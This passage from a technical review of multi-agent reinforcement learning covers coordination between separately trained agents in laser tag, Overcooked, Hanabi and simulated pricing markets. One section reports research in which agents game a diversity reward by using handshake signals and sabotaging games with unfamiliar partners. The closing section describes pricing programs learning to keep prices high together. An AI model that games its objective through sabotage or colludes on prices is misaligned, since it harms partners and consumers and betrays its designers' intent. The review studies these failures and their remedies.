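| Double oracle | A Nash equilibrium of the payoff table |

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the choice of mixture matters. Suppose both players start with only rock. Double oracle first adds paper. With only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper, so double oracle adds scissors next. With all three actions, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and the search ends. Fictitious play also adds paper first, but then responds to an equal mixture of rock and paper. Paper earns ½ on average against this mixture and scissors earns 0, so fictitious play adds paper again. It weights the existing policies equally, however well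 they do, so it can shift the mixture toward a policy only by adding that policy repeatedly.

Double oracle finds an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if its responses are exact. But Lanctot and colleagues point out that a response to one equilibrium can still be too narrow.

- If the game has several equilibria, the response fits only the one that the algorithm selected. In the left-right game, the first response to a random partner might be to go left. Going left is then the best choice in the table, and all later responses go left too. A second run could start with right and stay there.
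- Even in a zero-sum game, the response gets no practice in situations that equilibrium play never reaches, a weakness much like the one Littman conceded in minimax-Q.

As a compromise, Lanctot and colleagues keep every policy in the mixture. In a set of K + 1 policies, each has a probability of at least γ/(K + 1), where γ is now an exploration setting, not the discount factor. With γ = 0.4 and ten policies, each appears in at least 4% of episodes. One of their rules for computing the mixture raises the share of any policy that earns more than the current average and lowers the share of the others, but never below this minimum. Weak and outdated partners therefore stay in training, but the mixture cannot include a kind of partner that the run never produced. In the left-right example, the set would still contain no policy that reliably goes right.

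### What the parallel version gained and what it cost

The full algorithm takes a lot of computation. With n agents and K policies each, the payoff table has Kⁿ entries, and each new policy may have to relearn basic skills from scratch. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version called deep cognitive hierarchies. They fix the number of levels in advance and train all of them at once. Each policy trains against a mixture of slightly outdated copies of partner policies from its own level and below. They set the mixture using running estimates of how well each policy does, so they don't need a payoff table. With two agents and ten levels, 20 policies learn at the same time.

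| Task | Score with training partner | Score with partner from another run | Loss | Training-partner score compared with independent learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% | −7% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% | +17% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% | −7% |
| Gathering | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% | −5% |
| Pathfinding | 90.15 | 91.49 | none | −17% |

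(The reported loss for the middle map again differs from the one its scores imply, which is 13.1%.)

After training with varied partners, mixed pairs on the largest map scored almost three times as much as before, while the original pairs lost only 7%. On the middle map, both kinds of pair improved. But in gathering and pathfinding, mixed pairs had lost almost no reward to begin with, and training with varied partners only lowered the scores. Mixed pairs in pathfinding dropped from 106.32 to 91.49. A designer therefore has reason to measure the loss before using this training method.

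A few levels provided most of the benefit. On the largest map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. Lanctot and colleagues also tested the top-level policies alone, which lost 14.7% on the smallest map, 27% on the middle one and 11.8% on the largest. Playing the whole mixture therefore helped on the two smaller maps and slightly hurt on the largest.

In a small poker game, both PSRO and its parallel version earned more against fixed opponents than a neural-network version of fictitious play, but fictitious play ended with lower exploitability. The paper suggests that the two PSRO methods trade some precision in finding the equilibrium for the ability to adapt.

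Later researchers have mainly tried to make the method more efficient. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) survey these efforts in *Policy Space Response Oracles*. They consider the method promising because it focuses on a sufficient subset of strategies when a game has too many to analyse. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) argues that the original procedure needs a lot of data and does not guarantee a good response in complex tasks.

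### Partner populations in Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced a test based on the video game Overcooked, which researchers then adopted to study cooperative agents. Two cooks share a small kitchen and receive the same reward for each soup they deliver. Agents that had trained together did very well with each other, but when paired with a model that imitates human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

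Fictitious co-play, from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), trains an agent against a varied set of partners. The researchers trained 32 partners in self-play from different random seeds and saved a copy of each at the start of training, when it earned half its final reward, and at the end. They then froze all the copies and trained one new agent as a best response to the whole pool. This is a single round of PSRO with equal weights on a set of policies produced by self-play.

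Including partially trained partners in the training pool mattered most. The new agent and a partner that imitated human play delivered 10.6 soups per episode, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained partners. In a study with 114 people, agents trained by fictitious co-play also scored higher than those trained by the other methods tested, and participants preferred them.

The pool of training partners still limits what the agent can handle. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice. Every partner trained for reward alone makes onion soup, so the final agent never trains with one that prefers tomatoes. When a person starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it. Adding partners trained from other random seeds would not help, because they would also learn to make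 onion soup.

In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) found a similar limit in a predator-prey task and four StarCraft battles. They trained agents with teams from five different learning algorithms, then tested them with teams from the same algorithms but new random seeds, and performance dropped consistently. Agents that also learned to model their teammates' behaviour did significantly better with the new teams in three of the five tasks, but they still lost reward.

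A larger pool creates another difficulty, because one policy has to respond to everyone in it. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that training then tends to produce a generalist that does tolerably well with most partners and adapts to none. Their method sorts the pool into groups, using a similarity score for two runs A and B:

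s(A, B) = (sum of the two mixed pairs' returns) / (sum of the two original pairs' returns).

This is one minus the proportional loss from the laser tag experiment, calculated for just two runs. Ni and colleagues then train one specialist for each group. During play, their agent predicts the partner's intentions from what it has seen, identifies the group the partner most resembles, and uses that group's specialist.

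This method matched or beat a single best response in six of seven Overcooked kitchens when the agents saw the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they saw only part of it. In a hard kitchen, enlarging the pool from 5 to 75 partners helped both methods, but helped the specialists more.

### Unfamiliar situations and conflicting conventions

A mixed pair can lose reward even when the agents' conventions do not conflict. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light either of two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which one lights. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

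Alice always sends the message, because odd or even identifies the animal whichever button she presses. Yet Alices and Bobs from separately trained pairs failed when matched with each other. Each Bob had seen only the bulbs his own Alice used during training, so he had never learned what to do when another lit up. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice.

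To find out how much of the loss in Overcooked has this cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents in each of five kitchens. They then repeated the training with one change. At intervals, they let agents from different runs play together, saved every tenth state, and used these states as starting points for further training. Each agent still trained only with its own partner, so agents from different runs could not develop a shared convention. The table applies the laser tag formula to the agents' average scores.

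| Kitchen | Ordinary training: own partner / other runs | Loss | Added starting states: own partner / other runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 1% | 259 / 255 | 2% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0% | 277 / 276 | 0% |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 55% | 269 / 198 | 26% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 31% | 200 / 193 | 4% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 64% | 184 / 140 | 24% |

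Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states cause most of the loss in Overcooked. The results from Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit support this well. The support is weaker in Coordination Ring, where scores with agents from other runs doubled but 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained. The added states also came from games with the same agents that later served as test partners, so the experiment separates two causes of failure but does not show how the agents would do with partners from outside the group.

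Given this finding, earlier successes in Overcooked may owe little to better coordination. Training with a varied pool of partners exposes an agent to more situations as well as more conventions, and either could raise its score with new partners. Lanctot and colleagues did not separate these two causes in laser tag, so the same uncertainty applies to their results.

### Strategic risk aversion

Instead of a pool of partners, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, give each agent an adversary that imitates its partner imperfectly. They argue that many trained pairs break because one agent has learned to leave the work to the other. The remedy is to make the agent prepare for a partner that behaves somewhat worse than expected. If x is the agent's policy and y its partner's, the agent maximises

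min over p of [U(x, p) + KL(p, y)/τ],

plus a small bonus for keeping its choices random. U is the expected return, and p is the policy of the adversary that stands in for the partner. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p, y), measures how far p departs from y. When τ is close to zero, any departure is too expensive for the adversary, and the agent learns an ordinary best response. As τ grows, the adversary becomes free to do its worst, and the agent approaches the cautious policy that minimax-Q looks for.

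One of their examples shows why this discourages free-riding. Two agents both receive 1 if at least one of them contributes, and contributing costs 0.4. An agent that contributes gets 0.6 for certain. Suppose that the other agent contributes 95% of the time. The expected return from doing nothing is then 0.95, so an ordinary learner does nothing. For a risk-averse agent, the minimum above works out to

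−ln(0.95e^(−τ) + 0.05)/τ.

This is 0.92 at τ = 1, where doing nothing still looks better, and 0.30 at τ = 10, where contributing is better. The switch happens at about τ = 4.7. Qu and colleagues prove a more general result for two-player symmetric games with a shared reward and private costs. For every gap δ between the two agents' expected costs, there is a level of risk aversion above which no equilibrium has a larger gap.

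Risk aversion can even raise the agents' returns. In another example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance d, and each is penalised for its own effort. At the ordinary equilibrium, each pushes with a force of d/3, but their combined return is highest at 0.4d each. With risk aversion, each robot pushes harder to guard against a partner that pushes too little. The average force becomes d/(3 − τε), where ε is the weight of the bonus for randomness. At τε = 0.5, both reach 0.4d. Above that, they push too hard and their returns fall.

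Qu and colleagues compared their algorithm with independent proximal policy optimisation (independent PPO), giving both the same amount of experience.

- In a simplified Overcooked, the agents share rewards for moving onions into a pot, but each pays for its own movements. Independent PPO always produced a pair in which one agent avoided moving and left the work to its partner. Two such free-riders from different runs did badly together. With τ = 10, both agents worked, their training scores were higher, and a change of partner made no difference.
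- In a game of tag, two chasers pursue a runner. The risk-averse chasers scored slightly lower in training, but they kept almost all of their score with new partners and a new runner, while the ordinary chasers lost much of theirs.
- In a debate task, two small language models solved school mathematics problems over three rounds, each seeing the other's previous answers. The researchers paired models of different sizes that had trained separately with the same method. The share of problems that both models got right rose by between 2.8% and 19.3% in relative terms. The largest increase was from 71.1% to 84.8%.

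The debate result is harder to interpret than the other two. In one pair, both models were right on 87.3% of problems, but the smaller one was right on only 40.5% when its partner was a weak, untrained model. It had probably adopted many of its stronger partner's answers, which is useful teamwork but doesn't show that it can resist a misleading partner. The risk-averse models also did better with the weak partner, by 1.8% to 14.5% in relative terms, which is more direct evidence of robustness.

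These experiments do not compare risk aversion with partner populations, so they do not show which works better. Risk aversion is also meant to deal with unreliable partners, not arbitrary conventions. In the left-right game, an agent whose partner almost always goes left still does best by going left at moderate levels of τ. Agents in another run can settle on right for the same reason.

### A mixed team that coped with a new teammate

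In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, a small study from December 2025, LeRoy and Kolb questioned whether ordinary training needs such remedies at all. Their task has two drones, which chase moving targets, and two observers. When an observer spots a target, nearby drones can see it too, even if it is outside their own range.

They compared independent PPO with a method that rotates teammates. For the rotation method, they trained three policies for each of the four agents, using a different learning algorithm for each policy, and drew one of the three in every episode. They ran this training for nine million steps instead of three million so that each policy got as much practice as in ordinary training. In each test episode, they replaced one randomly chosen team member with a policy trained by a fourth algorithm.

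| Training method | Mean reward with training teammates (standard deviation) | Mean reward with one new teammate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 125.06 (141.62) | 129.38 (153.70) |
| Rotating teammates | 153.38 (157.39) | 174.52 (180.29) |

Independent PPO lost no reward when a new teammate joined. Rotation gave a higher average reward, but LeRoy and Kolb judge that the rewards vary too much for the difference to be statistically significant. They conclude that independent PPO had learned the game itself and could match the more complex method.

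The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. The average with rotation was 35% higher, and failing to detect a difference is not evidence that the methods are equal. If the standard deviations describe variation between episodes and the true difference is as large as the observed one, a standard test would need roughly 220 episodes per method for an 80% chance of detecting it. Overlapping standard deviations cannot establish whether the methods differ, because they describe how much single episodes vary, not how precisely the averages are known.

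LeRoy and Kolb suggest that independent learners generalise because their teammates keep changing during training, which stops them from relying on fixed habits. But the independent learners in laser tag also trained with changing teammates, and they lost up to 71.7% of their score. The task is a more likely explanation. An observer that finds targets helps any drone nearby, and a drone can chase a visible target whoever spotted it, so good play may depend little on a particular teammate, as in the gathering task. The test was also mild, since three of the four team members stayed the same. The result covers one environment and one type of new teammate, and it gives little reason to expect similar generalisation where agents must match each other's arbitrary choices.

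## Hanabi: excellent teams whose members cannot play with each other

Success in the card game Hanabi depends heavily on partners matching each other's arbitrary choices. Learning agents average about 24 points out of 25 with their training partners, but some of them score almost nothing with equally good partners from other training runs.

### The rules, and why hints invite private codes

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it adds. Players see their partners' cards but not their own.

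On each turn, a player does one of three things.

- Give a hint: name a colour or a number and point out all of a partner's cards that match it. This costs one of the team's eight tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it is not the next card in its stack, the team loses one of its three lives.

Losing the third life ends the game. Under the published rules the team then scores zero, although some researchers let it keep its points.

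*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposes the game as a test for learning agents. It calculates that a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to identify both the colour and the number of all 25 cards it needs to play. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. If a partner points out a single red card for no other obvious reason, that card is probably playable.

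Learning agents also develop such codes, but the codes differ between training runs. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour hints to signal that its partner could discard its fourth card. Another used the choice of colour to signal which card its partner should play.

Further training rarely changes a code once a team relies on it. A hint's meaning to the partner depends on all the situations in which the agent would give it. An agent that tries a new meaning alone therefore only confuses its partner, much as switching actions alone lowers the reward in the climbing game.

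### Near-perfect teams and failed mixed pairs

The best learned two-player team in Bard and colleagues' comparison averaged 23.92 points. To test new pairings, they took ten agents trained separately with one method and an eleventh trained with a different method, and played 1,000 games with every combination. Each agent averaged at least 20 points with its own training partner. Scores dropped sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored close to zero with every other agent.

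By contrast, separate runs of the second method, Rainbow, all reached nearly the same strategy. The agents mostly used number hints to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect the runs converged partly because Rainbow agents remember only the last action, which allows few codes. With their own training partners, Rainbow agents scored 20.64, lower than the first method's agents.

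Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured the loss for a stronger method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). They trained 12 agents per variant, using four network designs with three random seeds each. In some variants, the agents were also trained to predict whether each of their own cards was playable or safe to discard. Some variants used other-play, a training method explained below. The last column applies the laser tag formula.

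| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with partner from another run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 89% |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 36% |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 27% |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 8% |

The first row shows a cause of failure that was absent from the climbing game. No team can average more than 25, so neither member of an average SAD team could add more than 1.03 points by changing its own policy. Each agent's policy is therefore nearly a best response to its partner's, and the pair is close to both an equilibrium and a joint optimum. Mixed pairs still averaged only 2.52. In one such pair, an agent named a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

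The size of the loss depends on what differs between the runs. A publicly available SAD agent averaged 23.99 with its training partner and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Hu and colleagues had picked this agent for its good results with other partners, so it was not typical.

An agent's score with a new partner depends largely on how closely that partner resembles its training partner. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, trained 30 Hanabi agents with three methods and tested all 900 combinations. For each pair, they measured how often the new partner chose the same action the agent's training partner would have chosen. Scores rose almost linearly with this share, with correlations between 0.874 and 0.905. The share is a practical measure related to the ε in the bound on changing partners,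 but it counts only the situations that the new pair reaches.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, without communicating. If they pull the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Ordinary training produces a pair that always pulls the same 1-point lever, but the choice among the nine is arbitrary, as in the left-right game, and may differ between runs. Two agents from different runs match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 on average. If both pulled the 0.9 lever, they would always earn 0.9. Training a pair for the highest return will never select this lever, because the pair would score less than it does with a 1-point lever.

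Training with a varied population of partners does not find it either. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that partners trained in the ordinary way all pull 1-point levers. The best response to them is to pull one of these levers too, which again earns 1/9 of a point on average.

The 0.9 lever is the right choice only if the other agent's designer has also prepared it to play with an unfamiliar partner. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a training method whose agents, trained in separate runs, play well together without having practised together.

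### Other-play

Other-play trains an agent with a partner that may have broken ties between equivalent choices differently. It needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways to relabel the states, actions and observations without changing any transition probability, observation probability or reward. In the lever game, any reordering of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9-point lever is not, because that would change a reward.

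A relabelling also turns a policy into another policy. If π₂ always pulls lever 3 and φ renames lever 3 as lever 7, then φ(π₂) always pulls lever 7. Ordinary training maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected return of the pair. Other-play instead maximises

J_OP(π₁, π₂) = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where every symmetry φ in the list has equal weight.

Suppose both agents pull the 0.9 lever with probability q. When both pull a 1-point lever, random relabelling makes them match one time in nine, however firmly each prefers a particular lever. Their other-play return is therefore

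0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

This is 1/9 at q = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at q = 1. A learner may still miss the maximum, for the same reason as in the climbing game. If the partner pulls the 0.9 lever less than about 11% of the time, the other levers give a higher average reward. Hu and colleagues report that their other-play learners, run with 30 random seeds, did settle on the 0.9 lever.

One training method for Hanabi randomly relabels the five colours, which can be reordered in 120 ways. In every training game, each agent sees the colours under its own relabelling, so what one agent sees as red may be blue to the other. A code such as "red means play your first card" then stops working, but the agents can still use the literal information in a hint.

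As the table shows, other-play raised the average score of mixed SAD pairs from 2.52 to 15.32 and hardly changed the scores of the original pairs. It also seemed to help agents play with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with the public SAD agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the SAD agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. Teams in this test kept their points even if they lost all their lives.

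The benefit of other-play may depend on the experimental setup. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the average score of mixed Hanabi pairs from 13.55 to 11.93 for one method, from 7.70 to 6.11 for another, and from 14.12 to 11.35 for SAD. The standard errors are about 1 point, so only the drop for SAD is much larger than chance variation. Even without other-play, their SAD agents had lost far less from mixing than those in the table. They propose a simpler remedy, which is to replace 20% of the partner's actions with random ones late in training. This raised the three scores to 15.72, 11.38 and 14.70.

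Other-play also leaves some codes intact. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours cannot disrupt this code, because a hint of any colour means the same thing. Someone must also supply the list of symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard.

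Cui and colleagues avoid this step with k-level reasoning, in which the agent at each level learns a best response to the agent one level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this in Hanabi without success, but Cui and colleagues obtained competitive results by training all the levels at the same time.

### Off-belief learning

Other-play removes codes based on known symmetries. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead controls how an agent interprets its partner's past actions.

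1. Choose a starting policy π₀, usually one that acts at random.
2. At each decision, work out how likely each possible hand is, assuming that π₀ chose all past actions. A hint from a random player reveals nothing beyond its literal content.
3. For each available action a, estimate the return Q(a) if all players follow the new policy, π₁, from then on.
4. Let π₁ choose each action with probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/T), where T is a small temperature.

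Suppose that the green stack is empty, no green card is visible yet, and the partner points out one green card. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so the agent gives the card a 30% chance of being playable. It does not consider why the partner gave the hint.

Separating past from future matters in step 3. An agent trained as an ordinary best response to a random partner would have little reason to give hints, because the partner would go on acting at random. Off-belief learning assumes that the partner will respond sensibly, so the agent learns to give hints that are useful for their literal content.

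Hu and colleagues prove that for a given π₀ and temperature, only one π₁ is possible. The reason is easiest to see by working backwards through a turn-based game of limited length. At the last move, the agent's beliefs depend only on π₀, so the value of each action is fixed. These values determine the policy for that move, which determines the values at the move before, and so on. In ordinary training, however, beliefs depend on the partner's policy and the partner's policy depends on beliefs, so several combinations of beliefs and policies can be stable. If separate runs of off-belief learning find the exact solution, agents from different runs will play together as well as agents from the same run.

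The policy that off-belief learning produces, π₁, need not be an equilibrium, because an agent could often gain by considering why its partner gave a hint, and π₁ ignores this. Other Hanabi teams are near equilibrium, but their members fail when paired with agents they did not train with. Off-belief learning makes agents compatible by giving up some of the score a best response would get.

With a random π₀, pairs averaged 20.92 points, about three fewer than the best teams with private codes. Repeating the procedure, using the first result (level 1) as the starting policy for level 2 and so on, recovers most of the difference. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner gives hints for a reason, so it would consider the green card more likely to be playable. Hu and colleagues report that agents from separate runs scored significantly higher together than agents trained with earlier methods,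 particularly at the higher levels. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) gives an average of 24.16 for level 5 agents.

### What designers may agree on beforehand

Two designers could avoid the problem by using identical agents or publishing a list of codes, so a definition of zero-shot coordination must specify what they may share. In the 2020 formulation by Hu and colleagues, the designers agree on one learning algorithm but not on labels for actions, observations or states. Each designer trains a complete team and keeps one agent, and the kept agents then play together once.

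Treutlein and colleagues formalised the problem of coordinating separately trained agents by giving each designer a randomly relabelled copy of the same game. They showed that other-play is not always the best algorithm for this problem, because several policies can maximise the other-play return and these may be incompatible with each other. Hu and colleagues had argued that other-play is the best algorithm, but they assumed that only one policy maximises this return.

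A two-round version of the left-right game shows how this can happen. Suppose both agents see each other's first move, and the moves match. They can match again if both agents repeat their move or if both switch sides. Neither rule depends on which side is called left, so both rules earn the same return under other-play. If an agent from one training run learns to repeat and an agent from another learns to switch, the two will fail in the second round whenever their first moves match.

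Adding a tie-breaking rule fixes this by picking the same solution in every run, regardless of the labels. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal for the label-free problem, and that when both designers use it, neither can gain by being the only one to switch to another algorithm.

Treutlein and colleagues do not consider a tie-breaking rule a satisfactory answer, because it is an arbitrary convention that the designers agreed on before training. If the best solution to the formal problem needs such a rule, the formal problem does not capture what researchers wanted from zero-shot coordination. They propose that designers share only high-level ideas for an algorithm, and not random seeds, parameters or code. They leave a precise definition to future work, and the boundary between a high-level idea and an implementation detail is not obvious.

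They also suggest that ties might explain why SAD with other-play still lost over 8 points in mixed pairs. If so, better optimisation within each run would not close the gap.

### Random seeds as a stand-in for independent designers

Most experiments on zero-shot coordination pair agents that come from the same code and differ only in their random seed. Independent designers would also make different choices about details. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether these choices matter for other-play, using Yokai, a cooperative game other researchers had proposed as an alternative to Hanabi.

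Wolski and colleagues built 22 versions of the method by varying details such as the network type, number of layers, discount factor and learning-rate schedule. They trained each version with eight random seeds and discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly with their own partners.

| Pairing | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same version | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
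| Different versions | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

Wolski and colleagues found no meaningful gap, which supports the usual practice of testing with random seeds. But the first average is uncertain by almost 0.3 in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. One team also created all the versions by changing known settings, whereas separate teams might interpret the method itself differently, for example by listing different symmetries. Wolski and colleagues acknowledge that the result covers one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one method for zero-shot coordination. In Hanabi, network design did appear to matter. The simplest networks trained with SAD and other-play worked together almost perfectly, and scores fell as the networks became more complex.

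### Finding conventions and creating signals during play

A low score between separately trained agents shows that their conventions differ, but not what the conventions are. Fukushima and Puphal measure conventions in Hanabi more directly. Each time an agent plays a card, they calculate the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual failure rate. If the predictions average 30% and 5% of plays fail, the gap is 25 percentage points.

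The gap was 1.57 points for level 1 off-belief agents, 21.68 for level 5 agents, and 26.16 for human players on a website whose community teaches a system of conventions. The human players averaged 18.52 points per game, well below the level 5 agents, so a large gap is not simply a sign of greater skill. Much of the remaining human advantage came from hints that point to one card in order to signal another, which none of the agents learned to use well.

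Fukushima and Puphal also blocked plays in situations where the agents relied on conventions. Blocking plays in one situation lowered the score only a little, because the agents partly conveyed the same meaning in other situations. Blocking them in several situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the separate reductions added up to only 0.77. If a designer removes one private convention, the agents may therefore convey its meaning through others.

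*ConventionPlay* identifies conventions from scores alone. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, start with a table X of the returns of every pair in a population of agents. One of their two methods approximates this table as

X ≈ ZWZᵀ,

where each row of Z gives one agent's degree of membership in each convention, and the diagonal matrix W gives the return when both agents follow the same convention. In the left-right game, agents from runs A and B belong to separate conventions that each pay 1, so Z and W are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The method assumes that any two agents with the same convention are compatible, and the designer has to choose the number of conventions.

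Sriraman and colleagues then train partners that can each follow only some of the conventions, and train a final agent with them. This agent learns to test what its partner can do and to steer it towards the best convention they both know. An agent trained only with inflexible partners would follow whatever convention its partner used, even a poor one. In their experiments, the new method did better than earlier methods when the partner could adapt.

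Sometimes the partners share no convention and have no distinctive option like the 0.9 lever. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. Each agent sees the colours and positions in a different order. Other-play stops the agents from learning a rule such as "always pick green", but gives them nothing to replace it. Two agents that choose independently at random match one time in five.

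Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see which parts of the scene its partner's network is focusing on, and train it to focus on the objects its partner will attend to next. The agents have seven steps to converge on a card before choosing. This method produced the highest scores when agents from separate training runs were paired, both in the card game and in two larger tasks, one of them a kitchen from OvercookedV2.

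The system has one advantage over agents trained with other-play alone. It translates each agent's focus into the other's view of the scene, which gives the pair a reliable way to point at the same object. The result shows that separately trained agents can use a shared signal if their designers first agree to build it in.

### When diversity training rewards sabotage

Another approach is to generate many different conventions on purpose and train an agent with all of them. A common way to do this is to train each new pair for a high score together and a low score with earlier agents. In simplified form, the new pair maximises

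(return with each other) − (return with the most compatible earlier agent).

The reward is meant to encourage new strategies, but an agent can also score well by recognising unfamiliar partners and then ruining the game (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*).

In one of Sarkar and colleagues' Overcooked examples, a cook starts by putting a plate in a strange place. Its training partner has learned to pick the plate up. If the plate isn't moved, that signals a different partner, and the cook sabotages the task. They call this kind of recognition signal a handshake. In Hanabi, agents trained in this way deliberately play unplayable cards, which ends the game early.

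Suppose a new pair copies an existing strategy and scores 24 with any partner. The objective, which is the pair's own score minus its score with strangers, is then 24 − 24 = 0. If the pair adds a handshake that lowers its own score by one point and its score with any stranger to zero, the objective rises to 23 − 0 = 23. The pair now appears very different from the earlier agents by this measure, although it plays the same strategy as they do once the handshake succeeds. An agent trained with such partners learns little about real alternative conventions.

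Sarkar and colleagues' remedy is mixed-play. The game begins with moves drawn from play with either the training partner or an earlier agent. At a random, unannounced moment, the training partner takes over, and the agent is rewarded for scoring well from that point on. A failed handshake therefore no longer reliably indicates that sabotage will be rewarded. In a study with human participants in Overcooked, an agent trained on the resulting conventions scored higher than agents trained by ordinary self-play or on strategies that differed only in their actions.

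ADVERSITY, an earlier method designed for Hanabi, uses the hidden cards to prevent sabotage. Like off-belief learning, it reinterprets an agent's observations by constructing another history that fits them. The observations are then equally likely with a familiar or an unfamiliar partner, so the agent cannot use them to tell when sabotage would be rewarded. Sarkar and colleagues note that this cannot work in games where the agents see everything, because there is no hidden information to reinterpret.

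## Pricing algorithms: cooperation that holds only with the training partner

Two competing sellers can each gain by undercutting the other, but both earn more if both keep prices high. Simulated pricing programs can learn to cooperate in this way but, much like Hanabi agents, they lose most of the benefit when they are paired with programs from another training run.

### Cooperation when a game repeats

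Pricing has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, where keeping prices high is cooperating and undercutting is defecting. With the rewards used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0), each agent earns more in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if they both cooperated than if they both defected.

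If the game repeats, an agent can base its next action on its partner's earlier actions. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. The table below shows the returns over an endless game with γ = 0.9, with the row agent's return first in each cell.

| | Partner: tit-for-tat | Partner: always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
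| Always defects | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Against tit-for-tat, an agent that defects once gains 2 immediately but loses 3 in the next round, because it has to accept 0 to restore cooperation. Cooperating is therefore a best response whenever 3γ is at least 2. Against a partner that always defects, the best response is also to defect. Two tit-for-tat agents are in equilibrium, and so are two agents that always defect. The folk theorem shows that the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria.

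Two cooperative equilibria can be incompatible. Suppose the agents in run A cooperate in every round, while those in run B take turns defecting, agent 1 in odd rounds and agent 2 in even rounds. In both runs, an agent defects permanently once it sees the other depart from the pattern. With γ = 0.9, both agents earn 30 in run A, while agents 1 and 2 earn 26.3 and 23.7 in run B. If agent 1 from run A is paired with agent 2 from run B, agent 1 cooperates in round 1. This breaks run B's pattern, so agent 2 defects from round 2 on. Agent 1 responds by defecting from round 3 on, and the two earn only 11.1 and 15.6.

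### Two sellers that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers and let a Q-learning program choose each seller's price. In every period, both programs pick one of 15 prices at the same time. A unit costs 1 to produce, and at prices p₁ and p₂ seller 1 sells

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1).

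The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. Each program remembers both prices from the previous period, so it has 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 Q-values to learn. The discount factor is 0.95. The programs begin by choosing prices at random and gradually explore less. A run ends when neither program's strategy has changed for 100,000 periods.

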